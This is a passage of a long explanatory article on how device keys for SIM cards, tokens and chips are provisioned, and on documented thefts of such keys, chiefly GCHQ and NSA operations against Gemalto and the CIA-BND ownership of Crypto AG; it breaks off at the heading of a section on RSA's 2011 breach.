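# Chip and card manufacturers as targets for the theft of key material

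## How device keys are made, delivered and used

SIM cards, security tokens and computer chips use cryptographic keys to prove their identity, encrypt traffic and check software. The manufacturer usually installs these keys or handles them on their way to the device, so a thief may target the manufacturer even though the devices themselves are in shops, pockets and data centres.

Chip and card manufacturers are targets for key theft mainly because they handle keys in batches and may hold a copy of every key they put into their products, at least for a time. Opening a single card in a laboratory yields only that card's key. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the NSA, its American counterpart, collected SIM card keys, and documents that became public in 2015 name the card maker Gemalto as a target.

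A per-device secret is a key that is unique to one chip or card and identifies it. Provisioning is the step that loads keys and identity data into a device; the SIM card industry calls it personalisation. What a thief gains from a stolen key depends on its reach, meaning how many devices it gives the thief power over and what the thief can do with them.

### Shared secrets and signing keys

In shared-secret cryptography, both ends hold the same key. To check a device, the other end sends it a random number. The device combines the number with its key and sends back the result, and the other end does the same calculation and compares the results. The method needs little enough computation to run on a small card. However, at least two copies of the key always exist, and whoever made and delivered them had the chance to keep another.

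Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key and signs messages with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. A signing key is a private key whose signature devices accept as an instruction or as proof of origin. Only one copy of it needs to exist, because devices need only the public key, which a thief could not use to sign anything.

### One SIM card, from factory to operator

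A SIM card and its mobile operator share one secret key, called Ki in GSM, the second-generation system, and K in later generations. 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks, reports in its *Study on Long Term Key Update Procedures (LTKUP)* (2019) that the card supplier typically generates this key at random for each card, in a secure environment. The key is 128 or 256 bits long.

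*Security Guidelines for Exchange of UICC Credentials* (2020), published by the mobile operators' trade association, GSMA, allows suppliers to use "diversification" instead of drawing every key at random. The supplier and operator each calculate a card's key from a master key, an input unique to the card and an agreed formula. Anyone with the master key, the inputs and the formula can recalculate a whole batch of keys without seeing the list. GSMA therefore recommends generating and storing master keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant machine that uses keys without revealing them, and classes software storage as vulnerable to known attacks.

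At the personalisation centre, a machine writes Ki into the card together with the IMSI, the number that identifies the subscription. The card uses Ki in its calculations but never sends it out. The operator needs the same key, so the supplier also sends it a file for each batch, listing the IMSI and Ki of every card.

3GPP does not standardise this delivery. GSMA's non-binding guidelines call for three layers of protection. The supplier encrypts each Ki separately under a transport key that the operator has generated, then encrypts the whole file, then sends it over a secure connection. The first layer matters most because it still protects the keys if someone steals the file. To exchange the transport key safely, the two companies first need a common secret, which they can build from several parts. Separate custodians send one another the parts, which can be on paper in tamper-evident bags,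 so that no courier carries enough to reconstruct the secret.

Practice has been looser than this. *PCS Harvesting at Scale*, an April 2010 GCHQ report that The Intercept published in 2015, described key files travelling by email or FTP under protection that the agency could break. Ten years after that report, GSMA still found it necessary to put email in its lowest category, "deprecated", and plain FTP and couriers one step above.

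The operator loads the file into its authentication centre, the part of the subscriber database that holds the keys. GSMA's *Security Guidelines for User Equipment and UICC Credential Storage* (2025) lists which machines hold which key, and for how long, in each generation of network. In a GSM network, only the card and the authentication centre keep Ki for the life of the subscription, but the key has also passed through the supplier's systems, the delivery channel, the operator's loading platform and any backups. GSMA advises against letting network staff handle the key files on their work computers during loading, a practice it classes as vulnerable to known attacks.

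With an embedded SIM (eSIM), a provisioning server can generate the secret key K and send it to the phone over the network with the rest of the subscription. Many keys still exist together in one place, but that place is the server rather than the factory.

3GPP lists seven ways these long-term keys might leak: a compromise of the factory or eSIM server, interception on the way to the operator, a compromise of the operator's equipment, an insider at either company, a misconfigured network, and two physical attacks on the card itself, one in the supply chain and one while somebody has "borrowed" the card from its owner. Only the physical attacks must be carried out card by card. Each of the others can expose a batch of keys or an operator's whole database. The list is a threat model and gives no frequencies, but it shows where the engineers expected keys to leak in bulk.

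The supplier usually generates another set of keys for each card, which operators use to change files and applications on the card over the air. 3GPP warns that an attacker who knows these keys may be able to read or alter parts of the card remotely. A thief inside a card maker can therefore gain some control over cards as well as the ability to eavesdrop.

### What an eavesdropper can do with Ki

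The GSM security specification from 3GPP (2021) sets out how a phone joins the network. The authentication centre picks an unpredictable number, RAND, and computes two values from it:

SRES = A3(Ki, RAND)

Kc = A8(Ki, RAND)

A3 and A8 are algorithms that both the card and the authentication centre can run. SRES is the expected response, and Kc is the session key that will encrypt the radio link. The authentication centre passes RAND, SRES and Kc to the network that is serving the phone, which never needs to see Ki. The serving network sends RAND to the phone. The card computes the same two values, the phone returns SRES, and if the answer matches, both sides begin to encrypt with Kc. A third algorithm, A5, stretches Kc into a long stream of bits, and the sender adds that stream to the message bit by bit:

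ciphertext = plaintext ⊕ A5 stream from Kc

The network has to send RAND unencrypted because it and the phone do not yet share a session key. A listener needs Ki to make use of RAND. With both, the listener can compute A8(Ki, RAND) to obtain Kc, as the phone's own card does, then generate the same A5 stream and subtract it from the recording.

The thief also needs the phone's IMSI to pick the right Ki from the stolen file. GSM phones normally use a temporary identity, but they send the IMSI unencrypted when they first register or when the network has lost track of the temporary one. The network encrypts each new temporary identity under Kc, so a thief who has identified a phone once can decrypt later changes and keep following it. The recording must include the most recent RAND, because a phone keeps the same Kc until its next authentication. The thief must also know which algorithms the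 operator uses, since 3GPP's *Algorithm A3* leaves the choice of A3 to each operator. These requirements are not much of an obstacle to an agency that already records radio traffic in bulk and reads the suppliers' correspondence.

An eavesdropper who has a SIM card's secret key, Ki, doesn't need to transmit anything, so neither the phone nor the network can detect the interception. The key decrypts old recordings as easily as new ones. It only gives access to the radio link, because GSM encryption covers the connection between phone and base station and is, in 3GPP's words, "not an end-to-end confidentiality service". Someone with access to the operator's network can listen there without any key, so stolen keys are most useful to an intelligence service that lacks such access.

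### What 3G and 4G add

According to *A Subscriber Identity Module for the IMT-2030 System*, GSM's procedure let the network authenticate the SIM but gave the SIM no way to authenticate the network, and it provided a 64-bit session key. The USIM, the card designed for 3G, has stayed in service through 4G and 5G, according to the same paper.

In 3G the network must also prove that it knows K. Along with RAND it sends a token, AUTN, which contains a sequence number in masked form and a code that only a holder of K could have computed. The card checks the code, and checks that the sequence number is in the expected range so that nobody can replay an old challenge. Only then does it answer. The formulas, which iTecSpec's *USIM Commands* reproduces from the 3GPP specification, have the same shape as in GSM:

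RES = f2(K, RAND)

CK = f3(K, RAND)

IK = f4(K, RAND)

RES is the response, CK encrypts the traffic, and IK protects messages against alteration. CK and IK are 128 bits each.

3G also uses an operator value. In MILENAGE, one of the standard sets of algorithms, the operator chooses a 128-bit number called OP. Combining OP with K gives OPc, which is likely to differ from card to card. The functions f2, f3 and f4 need OPc as well as K, so a thief who intercepts a file of K values alone cannot use them until he finds OP. According to 3GPP, operators typically send OP to the card maker by non-electronic means. But operators commonly use one OP for large batches of cards, and sometimes for all their subscribers, so a single leak removes this protection from every card that shares the OP. A thief inside the card maker may find both values there. GSMA also admits that at least one person will at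 some point know the whole of OP, because operators' authentication centres accept it only in one piece.

4G adds more steps to the key derivation. The phone and the home network derive a master key for the session from CK and IK, and separate keys for signalling, the base station and user data are then derived from that master key. These steps limit the damage if somebody breaks into one base station, but they don't protect against a thief who has the card's long-term key, because none of them adds a new secret.

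Anyone who holds K and the operator value can therefore eavesdrop passively on networks from GSM to 4G. Mutual authentication does not prevent this, because the eavesdropper transmits nothing. An attacker with the same values can also compute a valid AUTN and pose as the network, provided the sequence number is right. *Forward Secrecy Extension to the Improved Extensible Authentication Protocol Method*, by Arkko, Norrman and Preuß Mattsson, proposes an optional remedy for a later version of the procedure. It adds fresh temporary keys to each session, so that stealing a long-term key does not unlock sessions recorded earlier (forward secrecy). The paper attributes the weakness to the possibility that someone obtains the key material, not to the algorithms.

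### Chips that sign, and chips that check signatures

An attestation key is a private key inside a chip that signs statements about what the chip is and what it is running. Cloud customers rely on these statements when they send confidential data to someone else's processor. *ZTEE*, an article by Flashbots, a blockchain company that wants to depend less on chip makers, describes the usual sequence. During manufacture, a private key goes into the chip and the matching public key goes into a database. When the chip starts, it checks its own low-level software and signs a report. An attestation service, often run by the chip maker, checks the signature against the database and issues a certificate, which the customer then checks.

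With public-key cryptography, the party checking a chip does not need a copy of its private key. Stealing a database of public keys does not let a thief sign anything, but a thief who could add an entry to the database, or sign certificates as the maker, could pass off a fake chip as real. Whether a second copy of the private key exists depends on how the key got onto the chip. Some makers generate the key outside the chip and then burn it in. Flashbots calls this "key injection" and gives a provisioning secret in Intel's SGX security technology as an example. Whoever generates the key this way can keep a copy. Generating the key on the chip prevents this, but Flashbots points out that as many as ten parties may handle the chip during packaging and testing, when its defences may not yet be complete.

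The customer has no direct way to find out which of these happened. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024), a draft that argues for chips whose makers nobody has to trust, lists six assumptions behind current designs. Two of them are that neither the maker nor anyone else knows the secret at the root of the chip, and that the maker does not know the attestation keys. Neither author presents evidence that a maker has kept copies of such keys, but both say an outsider could not tell.

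Other chips hold no secret for this purpose and only check signatures. The maker fixes a public key, or a short fingerprint of it, in the silicon, and at power-on the chip runs start-up code only if the matching private key has signed it. The maker keeps this private key, which is called the firmware-signing key or boot-signing key. It is often also a root key, the key at the top of a chain of trust, which devices accept without further proof. Taking the chip apart yields only the public key. A thief who steals the private key can sign code for every device that carries the matching public key, whereas a thief of Ki values needs a separate key for each phone.

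### Five kinds of key

A token seed is the secret inside a small device that displays one-time login codes. The token and the login server both calculate the current code from the seed and the time, so the seed is a shared secret like Ki. The manufacturer may keep a record of the seeds it has shipped.

A governance root is a proposed type of root key whose holder could authorise, restrict or vouch for computation on every device that accepts it. It is intended for schemes in which a public authority would control the use of advanced chips. The holder might, for instance, sign time-limited licences that a chip needs to keep working. Technically, the key would resemble a firmware-signing key, except that devices from many makers could accept it.

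| Key | Who holds copies | What theft gives | Does use leave a trace? | How the owner replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ki | The card and the operator; the card maker or eSIM server, at least for a time | Reading radio traffic; impersonating the subscriber or the network | Listening leaves none; impersonation sends signals that the operator or phone could notice | New card or eSIM profile, and a new entry in the operator's database |
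| Token seed | The token and the login server; the maker, if it keeps records | Impersonating the user at login, often only with a PIN or password as well | A login record that looks like the user's own | New token, or a new seed where the token can take one |
| Attestation key | The chip; the maker too, if it injected the key | Impersonating a genuine chip, and so reading data that customers send to it | A valid-looking report; one identity turning up in two places may stand out | The maker revokes the public key; a chip with a burnt-in key may need replacing |
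| Firmware-signing key | The maker and anyone who signs for it; no device | Authorising any code on a whole product line, and through that code reading or disabling | The signed file, if somebody finds it and compares it with the maker's releases | New public key in every device, where the silicon has room for one |
| Governance root | The authority that runs the scheme; no device | Authorising computation; vouching for devices; disabling, if devices obey signed orders to stop | The signed licence or order, if devices report what they accept | Every device must accept a new root, by a method built in beforehand |

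The entries on tracing depend on whether the thief has to send anything. Arkko and colleagues observe that active attacks take far more resources than listening and are easier to detect, particularly at scale. Using a forged signature is always an active attack, because the signature has to reach a device to have any effect. But a signature made with the stolen key is mathematically valid, so the device cannot tell it from the owner's. The forgery is detected only if somebody notices that the owner never signed the file.

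Unlike the owner of a stolen object, the owner of a stolen key still has it. A thief who copied a governance root key could issue licences to anyone, but could not stop other chips from getting theirs, because the rightful authority would go on signing them. The thief could disable devices only if the chips were also designed to obey orders to stop. The designers therefore decide whether a stolen root key could be used for sabotage or only for evasion.

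Replacement is slow for every key in the table, and for Ki the delay is well documented. In 2019 3GPP found no standard way to update the key in a card already in use, so an operator that feared a leak could only reissue cards or eSIM profiles. *Study on detailed Long Term Key Update Process (LTKUP) detailed solutions* (2024), from the European standards body ETSI, examines possible remedies, but these were still at the study stage. Reissuing cards is expensive, but operators can do it one subscriber at a time while everyone else's phones keep working.

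A root key cannot be replaced gradually in this way. If devices accept a new root because the old root has signed it, a thief with a copy of the old root can also sign a new one, and may do so first. The maker or authority then needs a separate recovery key that devices trust above the stolen one, and thieves have reason to target that key instead.

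## Intelligence-service records: SIM keys and Crypto AG

On 19 February 2015 the American news website The Intercept (2015) published an article about the theft of SIM card keys, along with eleven secret documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had supplied. The most informative were a technical report, presentation slides and internal wiki pages from GCHQ, written by people who were collecting the keys or planning to.

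The documents describe two GCHQ operations that later accounts often confuse. In one, GCHQ intercepted email between card makers and mobile operators and extracted files of keys. In the other, it hacked into the computers of Gemalto, which made about two billion SIM cards a year for some 450 operators. The published counts of stolen keys come from the email interception. GCHQ made its boldest claim about the hacking, but no key count has been published for that operation.

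### Reading the suppliers' mail

*PCS Harvesting at Scale*, an April 2010 GCHQ report that The Intercept released with its article, describes collecting Ki values in transit as a core part of one team's work. The team's analysts had been doing this by hand, searching GCHQ's store of intercepted internet traffic for messages in which "Ki" and "IMSI" appeared close together, since a useful file has to contain both. A search might return several thousand messages, of which a few hundred held something of value. The analysts copied out the lists and passed them to another team, which broke the encryption where it was weak enough. The report also describes a test of a program that ran the search in bulk, picked out lines that looked like key lists, and noted which networks and email addresses were involved.

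The store held the communications of people and organisations that GCHQ had already selected as targets, so the results depended on whether the agency knew which employees handled key files. The work went through the agency's normal procedures. In the sample search in the report's appendix, the justification field contains the words "research into SIM card supply".

GCHQ tried the program on six periods of about two weeks each.

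| Period searched | Keys matched to a subscriber number |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2009 to 14 January 2010 | 7,802 |
| 13 to 28 January | 8,960 |
| 27 January to 11 February | 1,809 |
| 10 to 25 February | 2,348 or 2,848 (published copies differ) |
| 24 February to 11 March | 84,937 |
| 10 to 25 March | 473 |

One Somali operator accounted for 84,874 of the keys in the fifth trial. Without that batch, the six trials would have produced about 22,000 keys, most of them from Afghan networks. GCHQ was not interested in Somali operators at the time, and the analyst thought a manual search would probably have missed the file. GCHQ shared the file with the NSA. The number of keys obtained through this kind of theft varies widely, because one delivery file can hold more keys than months of ordinary correspondence.

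For two weeks in March and April 2010, GCHQ searched for keys from one Afghan operator both by hand and with the program. The manual search found 14 messages containing 27 subscriber numbers. The program found 12 messages, only three of them the same, containing 320 numbers, of which 26 belonged to that operator. It missed the other 11 messages from the manual search because they did not contain the word "IMSI", and most of them also spread the data over several lines. Several messages concerned a new activation or a replacement card, so some of the leaked keys came from everyday customer administration after the cards had left the factory.

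GCHQ had mostly targeted SIM suppliers and network operators. To check whether these were the right targets, the analyst sorted the email addresses that turned up with key traffic by type of organisation and counted the associations. Of the 1,719 associations, makers of network hardware, such as Huawei and Ericsson, had 743, network operators 603, general mail providers such as Gmail 298, SIM suppliers 38, and everyone else 37. The analyst had expected far more from the suppliers. The report suggests that perhaps they had adopted strong encryption and only the other groups were still exposed. The analyst also recommended checking that GCHQ's targeting of suppliers was up to date. The highest-scoring address was at Huawei and new to GCHQ, so the program was useful for finding new people to watch as well as keys.

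The method yielded almost no keys from Mobilink and Telenor, two Pakistani networks that The Intercept's article describes as priority targets. The analyst suggested that the networks might now be transferring keys more securely, or that GCHQ might be watching the wrong people. GCHQ already had a store of keys from both networks, which it must have obtained another way or earlier, so encrypting the deliveries had not protected all of these operators' keys.

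The report mentions two other sources of keys, both of which produced larger batches than the mail searches did. Partner agencies supplied keys on request. GCHQ also had techniques for generating Ki values, for which a small number of known keys "can often be used as seeds". The analyst does not explain how these techniques worked. They could not have worked on keys that a supplier had drawn independently at random, so some batches must have followed a pattern that GCHQ had discovered. Stealing a few keys from such a batch exposes many phones, even though each card has its own key.

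GCHQ obtained keys for managing SIM cards over the air as well as keys for eavesdropping. A slide on the successes of its trial lists "IMSI/Ki/KiC/Kid/Kik", of which the last three are the management keys. KIc encrypts the operator's remote commands, KID lets the card check that they are genuine, and KIK protects new keys sent to the card. Someone with the right set could send a card a command that it would accept as the operator's. Unlike passive listening, this requires sending a message to the phone. The slide does not give the number of these keys or indicate that GCHQ used them. The April 2010 report still listed extending the program to over-the-air keys and to UMTS, the 3G system, as future work.

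### 106,000 keys, 300,000 or "millions"

Three figures for the thefts are in circulation, and they measure different things.

The six trials add up to about 106,000 keys, the figure given in The Register's *Did NSA, GCHQ steal the secret key in YOUR phone SIM?* (2015). The sum is 106,829 in the copy on The Intercept's website and 106,329 in a scan held by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), because one digit differs between them. The total covers twelve weeks and includes only keys that the program could match to a subscriber number.

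The figure of 300,000 keys comes from the slide on successes, which attributes all of them to a Somali provider. The slide survives under a title that refers to the January-to-March trial, for which the report lists 84,874 keys for the main Somali operator. The Intercept's article treats 300,000 as a running total that GCHQ had reached by June. The figure could also be a count of entries before GCHQ removed duplicates and incomplete records. The same article mentions 85,000 keys from six email addresses and "nearly 100,000" Somali keys in March. These are almost certainly the same batch, since the 85,000 were nearly all Somali.

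The Intercept also wrote that GCHQ harvested "millions of keys" during the three months, without showing the calculation. The figure most likely comes from a chart in the report that compares the program's results with everything GCHQ took in over the quarter, network by network, on a scale that runs to ten million. Those totals include keys that GCHQ generated itself and keys from partner agencies, and the analyst warned that it was hard to tell when the partners had collected theirs. "Millions" may therefore be a fair description of all the keys GCHQ acquired in the quarter, but not of those it stole from card makers.

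According to an NSA document cited in the article, the agency could process between 12 and 22 million keys per second in 2009. This figure is a processing speed, and the document does not include the number of keys the NSA held.

None of these figures is a count of Gemalto keys. Gemalto later said it had never sold cards to the Somali operator. If that is true, another company's cards account for all of the 300,000 and about four fifths of the 106,000.

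### Inside Gemalto's network

GCHQ's interception method was becoming less useful while the agency was automating it. According to a footnote in the April 2010 report, PGP and similar strong encryption had become standard for large card makers when they exchanged files with operators. Encryption in transit does not protect a file from a thief who already has access to the computer where it is prepared. Also in April 2010, GCHQ and the NSA set up the Mobile Handset Exploitation Team, whose tasks included breaking into the networks of companies that made SIM cards. The timing is consistent with encryption being the reason for hacking card makers, but no published document confirms this.

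The agencies began with the employees. According to The Intercept's article, GCHQ used the NSA's X-KEYSCORE search system to go through the private email of engineers and other staff, looking for people with access to the company's core networks and key-generation systems. It also acquired usernames and passwords for Gemalto employees' Facebook accounts. GCHQ noticed one employee in Thailand because he was sending PGP-encrypted files, which suggested that he had something worth protecting. It noted that he would be "a good place to start" if the operation expanded, but did not claim to have decrypted his files.

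GCHQ called its programme against Gemalto DAPINO GAMMA. The best-known claim about it comes from a GCHQ slide, *CNE access to core mobile networks*. CNE, or computer network exploitation, is the agencies' term for hacking to collect information. According to the slide, GCHQ had "successfully implanted several machines" at Gemalto and believed that it had "their entire network", and the team that collected Ki values was working through the data.

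Mobile operators were exposed to key theft as well as card makers. The same slide lists hacked systems at operators. GCHQ had access to billing servers, where it could suppress the charges for text messages, and to authentication servers, where it could obtain "K's, Ki's and OTA keys" (OTA stands for over the air). An authentication server holds the keys of all the operator's subscribers, whichever company made their cards. The Intercept cites an earlier report that Australia's signals intelligence agency had stolen about 1.8 million keys from one Indonesian operator, six times the Somali figure.

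It is unclear how much the slide's phrase "entire network" covers. A GCHQ wiki page, *DAPINO GAMMA CNE Presence and IPT keys*, sets out the aims of a workshop on Gemalto. They include "getting into France HQ to get in to core data repositories" and finding addresses that might lead into one or more of the factories that personalised the cards. A Canadian university archive, which spells the title "DAPINO GAMME", dates the page to 2011, so GCHQ was still planning that year how to reach the places where the keys were most likely to be. The slide has no date to show whether it came before or after the wiki page. If it came before, "entire network" cannot have included those places. If it came after, GCHQ may have reached them by then.

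GCHQ continued to target Gemalto in 2011. It launched an operation called HIGHLAND FLING to mine the email accounts of Gemalto employees in France and Poland. By May, according to The Intercept, GCHQ's internal wiki listed more than a dozen Gemalto sites as targets, including sites in Mexico, Brazil, Russia, China and Singapore.

The workshop plan also included an item to "start process for a new supplier", the German company Giesecke and Devrient, a competitor of Gemalto. GCHQ had an email address there as a starting point and intended to work under its existing warrant for DAPINO GAMMA. The Intercept describes this operation only as in preparation, but the plan shows that GCHQ was interested in card makers as a class and could extend its work from one to the next with little extra planning.

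### Gemalto's reply

At first, a Gemalto executive told The Intercept that the security team could see no trace of the hacks, and the company told The Register that it could "make no link" between past attacks and the reported ones. But on 25 February, six days after the article appeared, Gemalto (2015) concluded in a longer reply that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened".

Gemalto now recalled two sophisticated intrusions from 2010. In June it had noticed somebody trying to spy on the office network at one of its French sites. In July somebody had sent emails with a malicious attachment to one of its customers, a mobile operator, from addresses that imitated Gemalto's. Gemalto had also detected several attempts to get into the computers of employees who dealt regularly with customers. It had told the customer and the authorities about the emails at the time, but could not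 identify the attacker. It linked the incidents to an intelligence operation only when it could read the attackers' own documents.

In the rest of its reply, the company argues that little was lost. It had a financial reason to reassure people, since its market value had fallen by half a billion dollars at one point after the article.

Gemalto's main claim is that the intruders reached only its office networks, which did not store SIM keys. The networks for card production and for products such as bank cards and passports were separate, and the company found no breach there. The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2015) reported objections the same day. Ronald Prins, co-founder of the Dutch security company Fox-IT, said that a true forensic investigation of such a complex environment was impossible in the time available. Christopher Soghoian, chief technologist at the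 ACLU, thought the company had simply asked its security team which attacks it had detected, which would not reveal attacks the team had missed.

These objections weaken the investigation without showing that its conclusion is wrong. GCHQ's wiki page supports Gemalto better, because it still lists the core repositories and the factories as future targets. Gemalto also pointed out that GCHQ's list of the company's personalisation centres included sites in Japan, Colombia and Italy, where it had none. If GCHQ was that poorly informed about the company, its belief that it had the "entire network" is somewhat suspect too. Nevertheless, the distinction between office and production networks is less reassuring than Gemalto suggested, because the employees who dealt with customers worked on the office network, and any key file they sent outside the secure system would have passed through it.

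Gemalto next argued that its deliveries were already safe. It said it had "widely deployed a secure transfer system with its customers" by 2010, and that only rare exceptions could have led to theft. GCHQ's footnote on strong encryption at large suppliers supports this. Gemalto also cited the failure against Pakistani networks as proof that interception did not work where operators used secure exchange, and confirmed that its own deliveries to Pakistani operators had used it. This evidence is weaker, because GCHQ's analyst had suggested secure transfer only as one possible explanation, along with bad targeting. The company also conceded that some operators and suppliers had chosen not to use secure methods, and only Gemalto knows how many exceptions it had.

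The company claimed that stolen keys would expose only 2G calls. Someone who intercepted 3G or 4G keys, it said, "would not be able to connect to the networks" and so could not spy on communications. This confuses connecting to a network with eavesdropping on it, which requires no connection. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had pointed out in an analysis quoted by The Register on the day of the leak that the 3G and 4G protocol, like GSM, lacks forward secrecy, so a stolen key can also decrypt old recordings. He thought stolen keys mattered more for 3G and 4G than for 2G, because 2G encryption was weak enough to attack without them.

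Gemalto had a point that K alone is not enough in 3G. As explained above, a thief also needs the operator's value, and some operators use their own algorithms as well. Green replied that Gemalto must then believe either that GCHQ could not have stolen the additional keys or that, even with the NSA's resources, it could not have reverse-engineered a proprietary mechanism. He thought neither belief was reasonable. GCHQ's documents support his view of the agency's intentions, since they show that it wanted to extend its program to 3G and was already obtaining K values from operators' authentication servers. However, keys from the 2010 trials probably exposed mostly 2G traffic, because most operators in the countries concerned still ran 2G networks.

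Gemalto added that most of these 2G cards were prepaid and lasted three to six months. This limits how long an agency could use a stolen key to intercept new calls, but the agency could still decrypt calls it recorded while the card was in use.

GCHQ counted how often email addresses of each type appeared in connection with key traffic, and SIM suppliers accounted for 38 of the 1,719 associations. Gemalto concluded that only 2 per cent of "the exchanges of encryption keys" came from suppliers. But the GCHQ analyst warned that a higher score did not necessarily mean more keys. A message with a very large number of keys in a single block got a low score, and bulk delivery files from card makers are the messages most likely to have that form. The figure also depends on whom GCHQ was watching, and the analyst suspected gaps among the suppliers in particular. The count is evidence that operators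 and hardware companies were careless with keys, but it cannot show that suppliers lost only 2 per cent of them.

Gemalto had a stronger argument when it noted that it had never sold cards to four of the twelve operators in the documents. This implies that it had sold cards to the other eight at some time.

### What governments did

Gemalto decided against legal action. Its chief executive, Olivier Piou, told reporters that "it's difficult to prove our conclusions legally" and that suing a state was costly, slow and rather arbitrary. Deutsche Telekom changed the encryption algorithms on its Gemalto cards, and Australia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation.

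In the Netherlands, where Gemalto had its official headquarters, the affair reached parliament within days. Gerard Schouw, intelligence spokesman for the opposition party D66, raised it in question time, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*, and compared it with a scene from a current spy film. The lower house's IT department offered members new SIM cards, and another member asked whether everyone should change theirs. The interior minister replied on 26 February in a letter, published as *Simkaarten Gemalto* (2015) by the AIVD, the Dutch general intelligence and security service. He wrote that the IT department had acted on its own initiative, not on the AIVD's advice, and that he saw no reason to recommend replacing cards. In the English translation on the blog cyberwar.nl, he refers readers to statements that Gemalto and the operator Vodafone had made the day before.

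The government had reassured the public before its own experts reported, relying partly on the word of the company concerned. When asked how many SIM keys the NSA might have, the minister replied in written answers from the Tweede Kamer (2015) that he had asked the AIVD to investigate the reports about Gemalto and expected this to take some months. He also admitted that he could not absolutely rule out that the AIVD received data a foreign service had obtained by methods illegal in the Netherlands, because services do not tell each other where their information comes from.

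Members of the French parliament put written questions to the foreign ministry. Le Borgn' (2015) submitted *Question N° 75237* in March and received an answer in April. Rouquet (2015) asked about the hacking of millions of cards in *Question N° 84648*, submitted in July. The ministry's answer appeared on 27 September 2016, more than fourteen months later, which was too late to help anyone deciding whether to replace a SIM card.

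### Crypto AG, a maker that belonged to the agencies

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. From 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned it in equal shares. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, working with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, reported this in February 2020, drawing on an internal CIA history completed in 2004 and an internal BND history compiled in 2008 from its officers' recollections. The Post published only excerpts, as its source had insisted, but American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were authentic.

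Boris Hagelin, the founder of Crypto AG, supplied the American army with a portable cipher machine during the Second World War. In the 1950s he came to an understanding with American intelligence that he would sell his best machines only to countries Washington approved and older, weaker models to the others, and the Americans would compensate him for lost business. In the 1960s, as the industry moved from mechanical to electronic machines, the NSA designed the inner workings of the company's new model. When Hagelin grew old, the CIA and the BND bought the company for about $5.75 million through a law firm in Liechtenstein, which hid the owners' names.

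Governments that bought Crypto AG's machines set their own keys and could change them as often as they liked. The agencies exploited a weakness in the algorithm that turned a key into a stream of cipher characters, and did not collect the keys themselves. The algorithm's output looked random enough to pass a customer's tests, but it had regularities that the NSA's cryptanalysts knew about. The agencies still had to intercept the messages, but they could then sometimes decrypt in seconds messages that might otherwise have taken months. Crypto AG sold secure machines to a few friendly governments and weakened ones to the rest.

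According to the CIA history, machines from Crypto AG accounted at times in the 1980s for roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. Customers including Iran, Libya, Egypt, Argentina, India and Pakistan paid for the equipment, and the two agencies that owned the company divided the profits. The CIA's historian called it "the intelligence coup of the century", but the agency was assessing its own project, so this judgement should be discounted a little. In November 2020, however, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the main facts and found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services owned the company and that it exported weak machines.

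GCHQ, which stole from Gemalto, had to hide from the company's security staff, whereas the CIA and the BND, which owned Crypto AG, had to hide their role from its customers. They had to do this while several hundred employees, including capable engineers, built and serviced the machines, and some of them noticed that something was wrong. In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer who had gone to Damascus after complaints from Syria and fixed the weakness in its machines. The agencies later recruited a Swedish mathematician to work inside the company and explain away awkward questions about the algorithms. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the salesmen, Hans Bühler, who knew nothing of the ownership, and held him for nine months. The BND, worried about exposure, sold its share to the CIA soon afterwards, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

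The usual defences against key theft do not protect customers from a manufacturer's owner. Better encryption of deliveries, separate networks and frequent key changes would all have hindered GCHQ's theft of SIM keys. They would not have protected Crypto AG's customers, because every new key went into the same weak algorithm. A customer can make a stolen key worthless by replacing it, but has to replace the whole product to remove a weak design.

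Owning a manufacturer gives an intelligence service access only to that manufacturer's customers. The Soviet Union and China distrusted Crypto AG's Western connections and never became customers. Stealing keys does not require the victim's trust, and GCHQ got its Somali keys from people who had probably never considered whether they were dealing with British intelligence.

A chip maker could betray its customers in the same way, for example by generating device keys with a predictable random number generator or by keeping copies of the keys it injects. Customers have no direct way to check (see the account of attestation keys above). Crypto AG is the best evidence that a maker of security equipment can betray its customers for decades, even when those customers are governments.

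### What such records prove

GCHQ's papers are strong evidence of intent. The people who wrote them were planning work for colleagues and had no reason to misstate their aims. They wanted the keys of whole populations of phones, chose card makers as one way to get them, and searched the private accounts of employees whom nobody suspected of anything. The papers are also good evidence of method and sustained effort. They describe a program, three months of trials, a joint team with the NSA, and a workshop whose aims already included the next supplier.

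The slides headed "Successes" are weaker evidence of success, because people presenting to their own organisation tend to put the results in a good light. The April 2010 report deserves more trust because it lists the messages the program missed and the networks that yielded nothing. Its numbers are also smaller, as one would expect from a more careful document.

The published documents show GCHQ taking keys from email, accessing operators' authentication servers and planting malware on machines at Gemalto, but none shows it inside the systems where Gemalto generated or stored keys. Gemalto's denial cannot settle the question, because it rests on a six-day review of logs from a period when the company had failed to recognise its attacker. In the best-known case of key theft from a card maker, the evidence therefore proves that keys were stolen in transit and that the card maker was hacked,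 but not that the two were connected.

How GCHQ obtained the keys matters for the design of any central key. If it took them only from the mail, a key that never travels would have been safe from that method. If it reached the key store, an agency of its calibre was able to get into a specialist security company and take the keys it was supposed to protect.

These records also cannot show how common such operations are. The Gemalto papers are public because one contractor copied them, and the Crypto AG histories because somebody gave them to journalists. Both sets of documents concern Western agencies. Soghoian advised Gemalto to look for Chinese, Russian and Israeli intruders too, but no comparable leak has shown whether there were any.

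## Breach investigations: RSA, Microsoft and SK Telecom

Breach investigations record the detection delay, which is the time between the theft of a key and its holder's discovery of the loss, and the cost of replacing the key. The GCHQ papers, written from the thieves' side, cannot supply either figure. The investigations also give some evidence about intelligence services outside the West, since American officials attribute two of the three thefts described below to China.

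Of the three companies, only RSA lost keys for devices it had made, its login tokens. Microsoft lost a key that signs logins to its cloud services, and SK Telecom, a South Korean mobile operator, lost data from its subscriber records. The Microsoft and SK Telecom cases are still relevant to chip and card makers because they involve the same kinds of keys. A mobile operator holds the Ki values that a card maker handles, for all its subscribers at once. A login-signing key is like a firmware-signing key or a governance root because anyone who holds it can produce signatures that a very large number of machines will accept.

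### RSA and the token seeds, 2011

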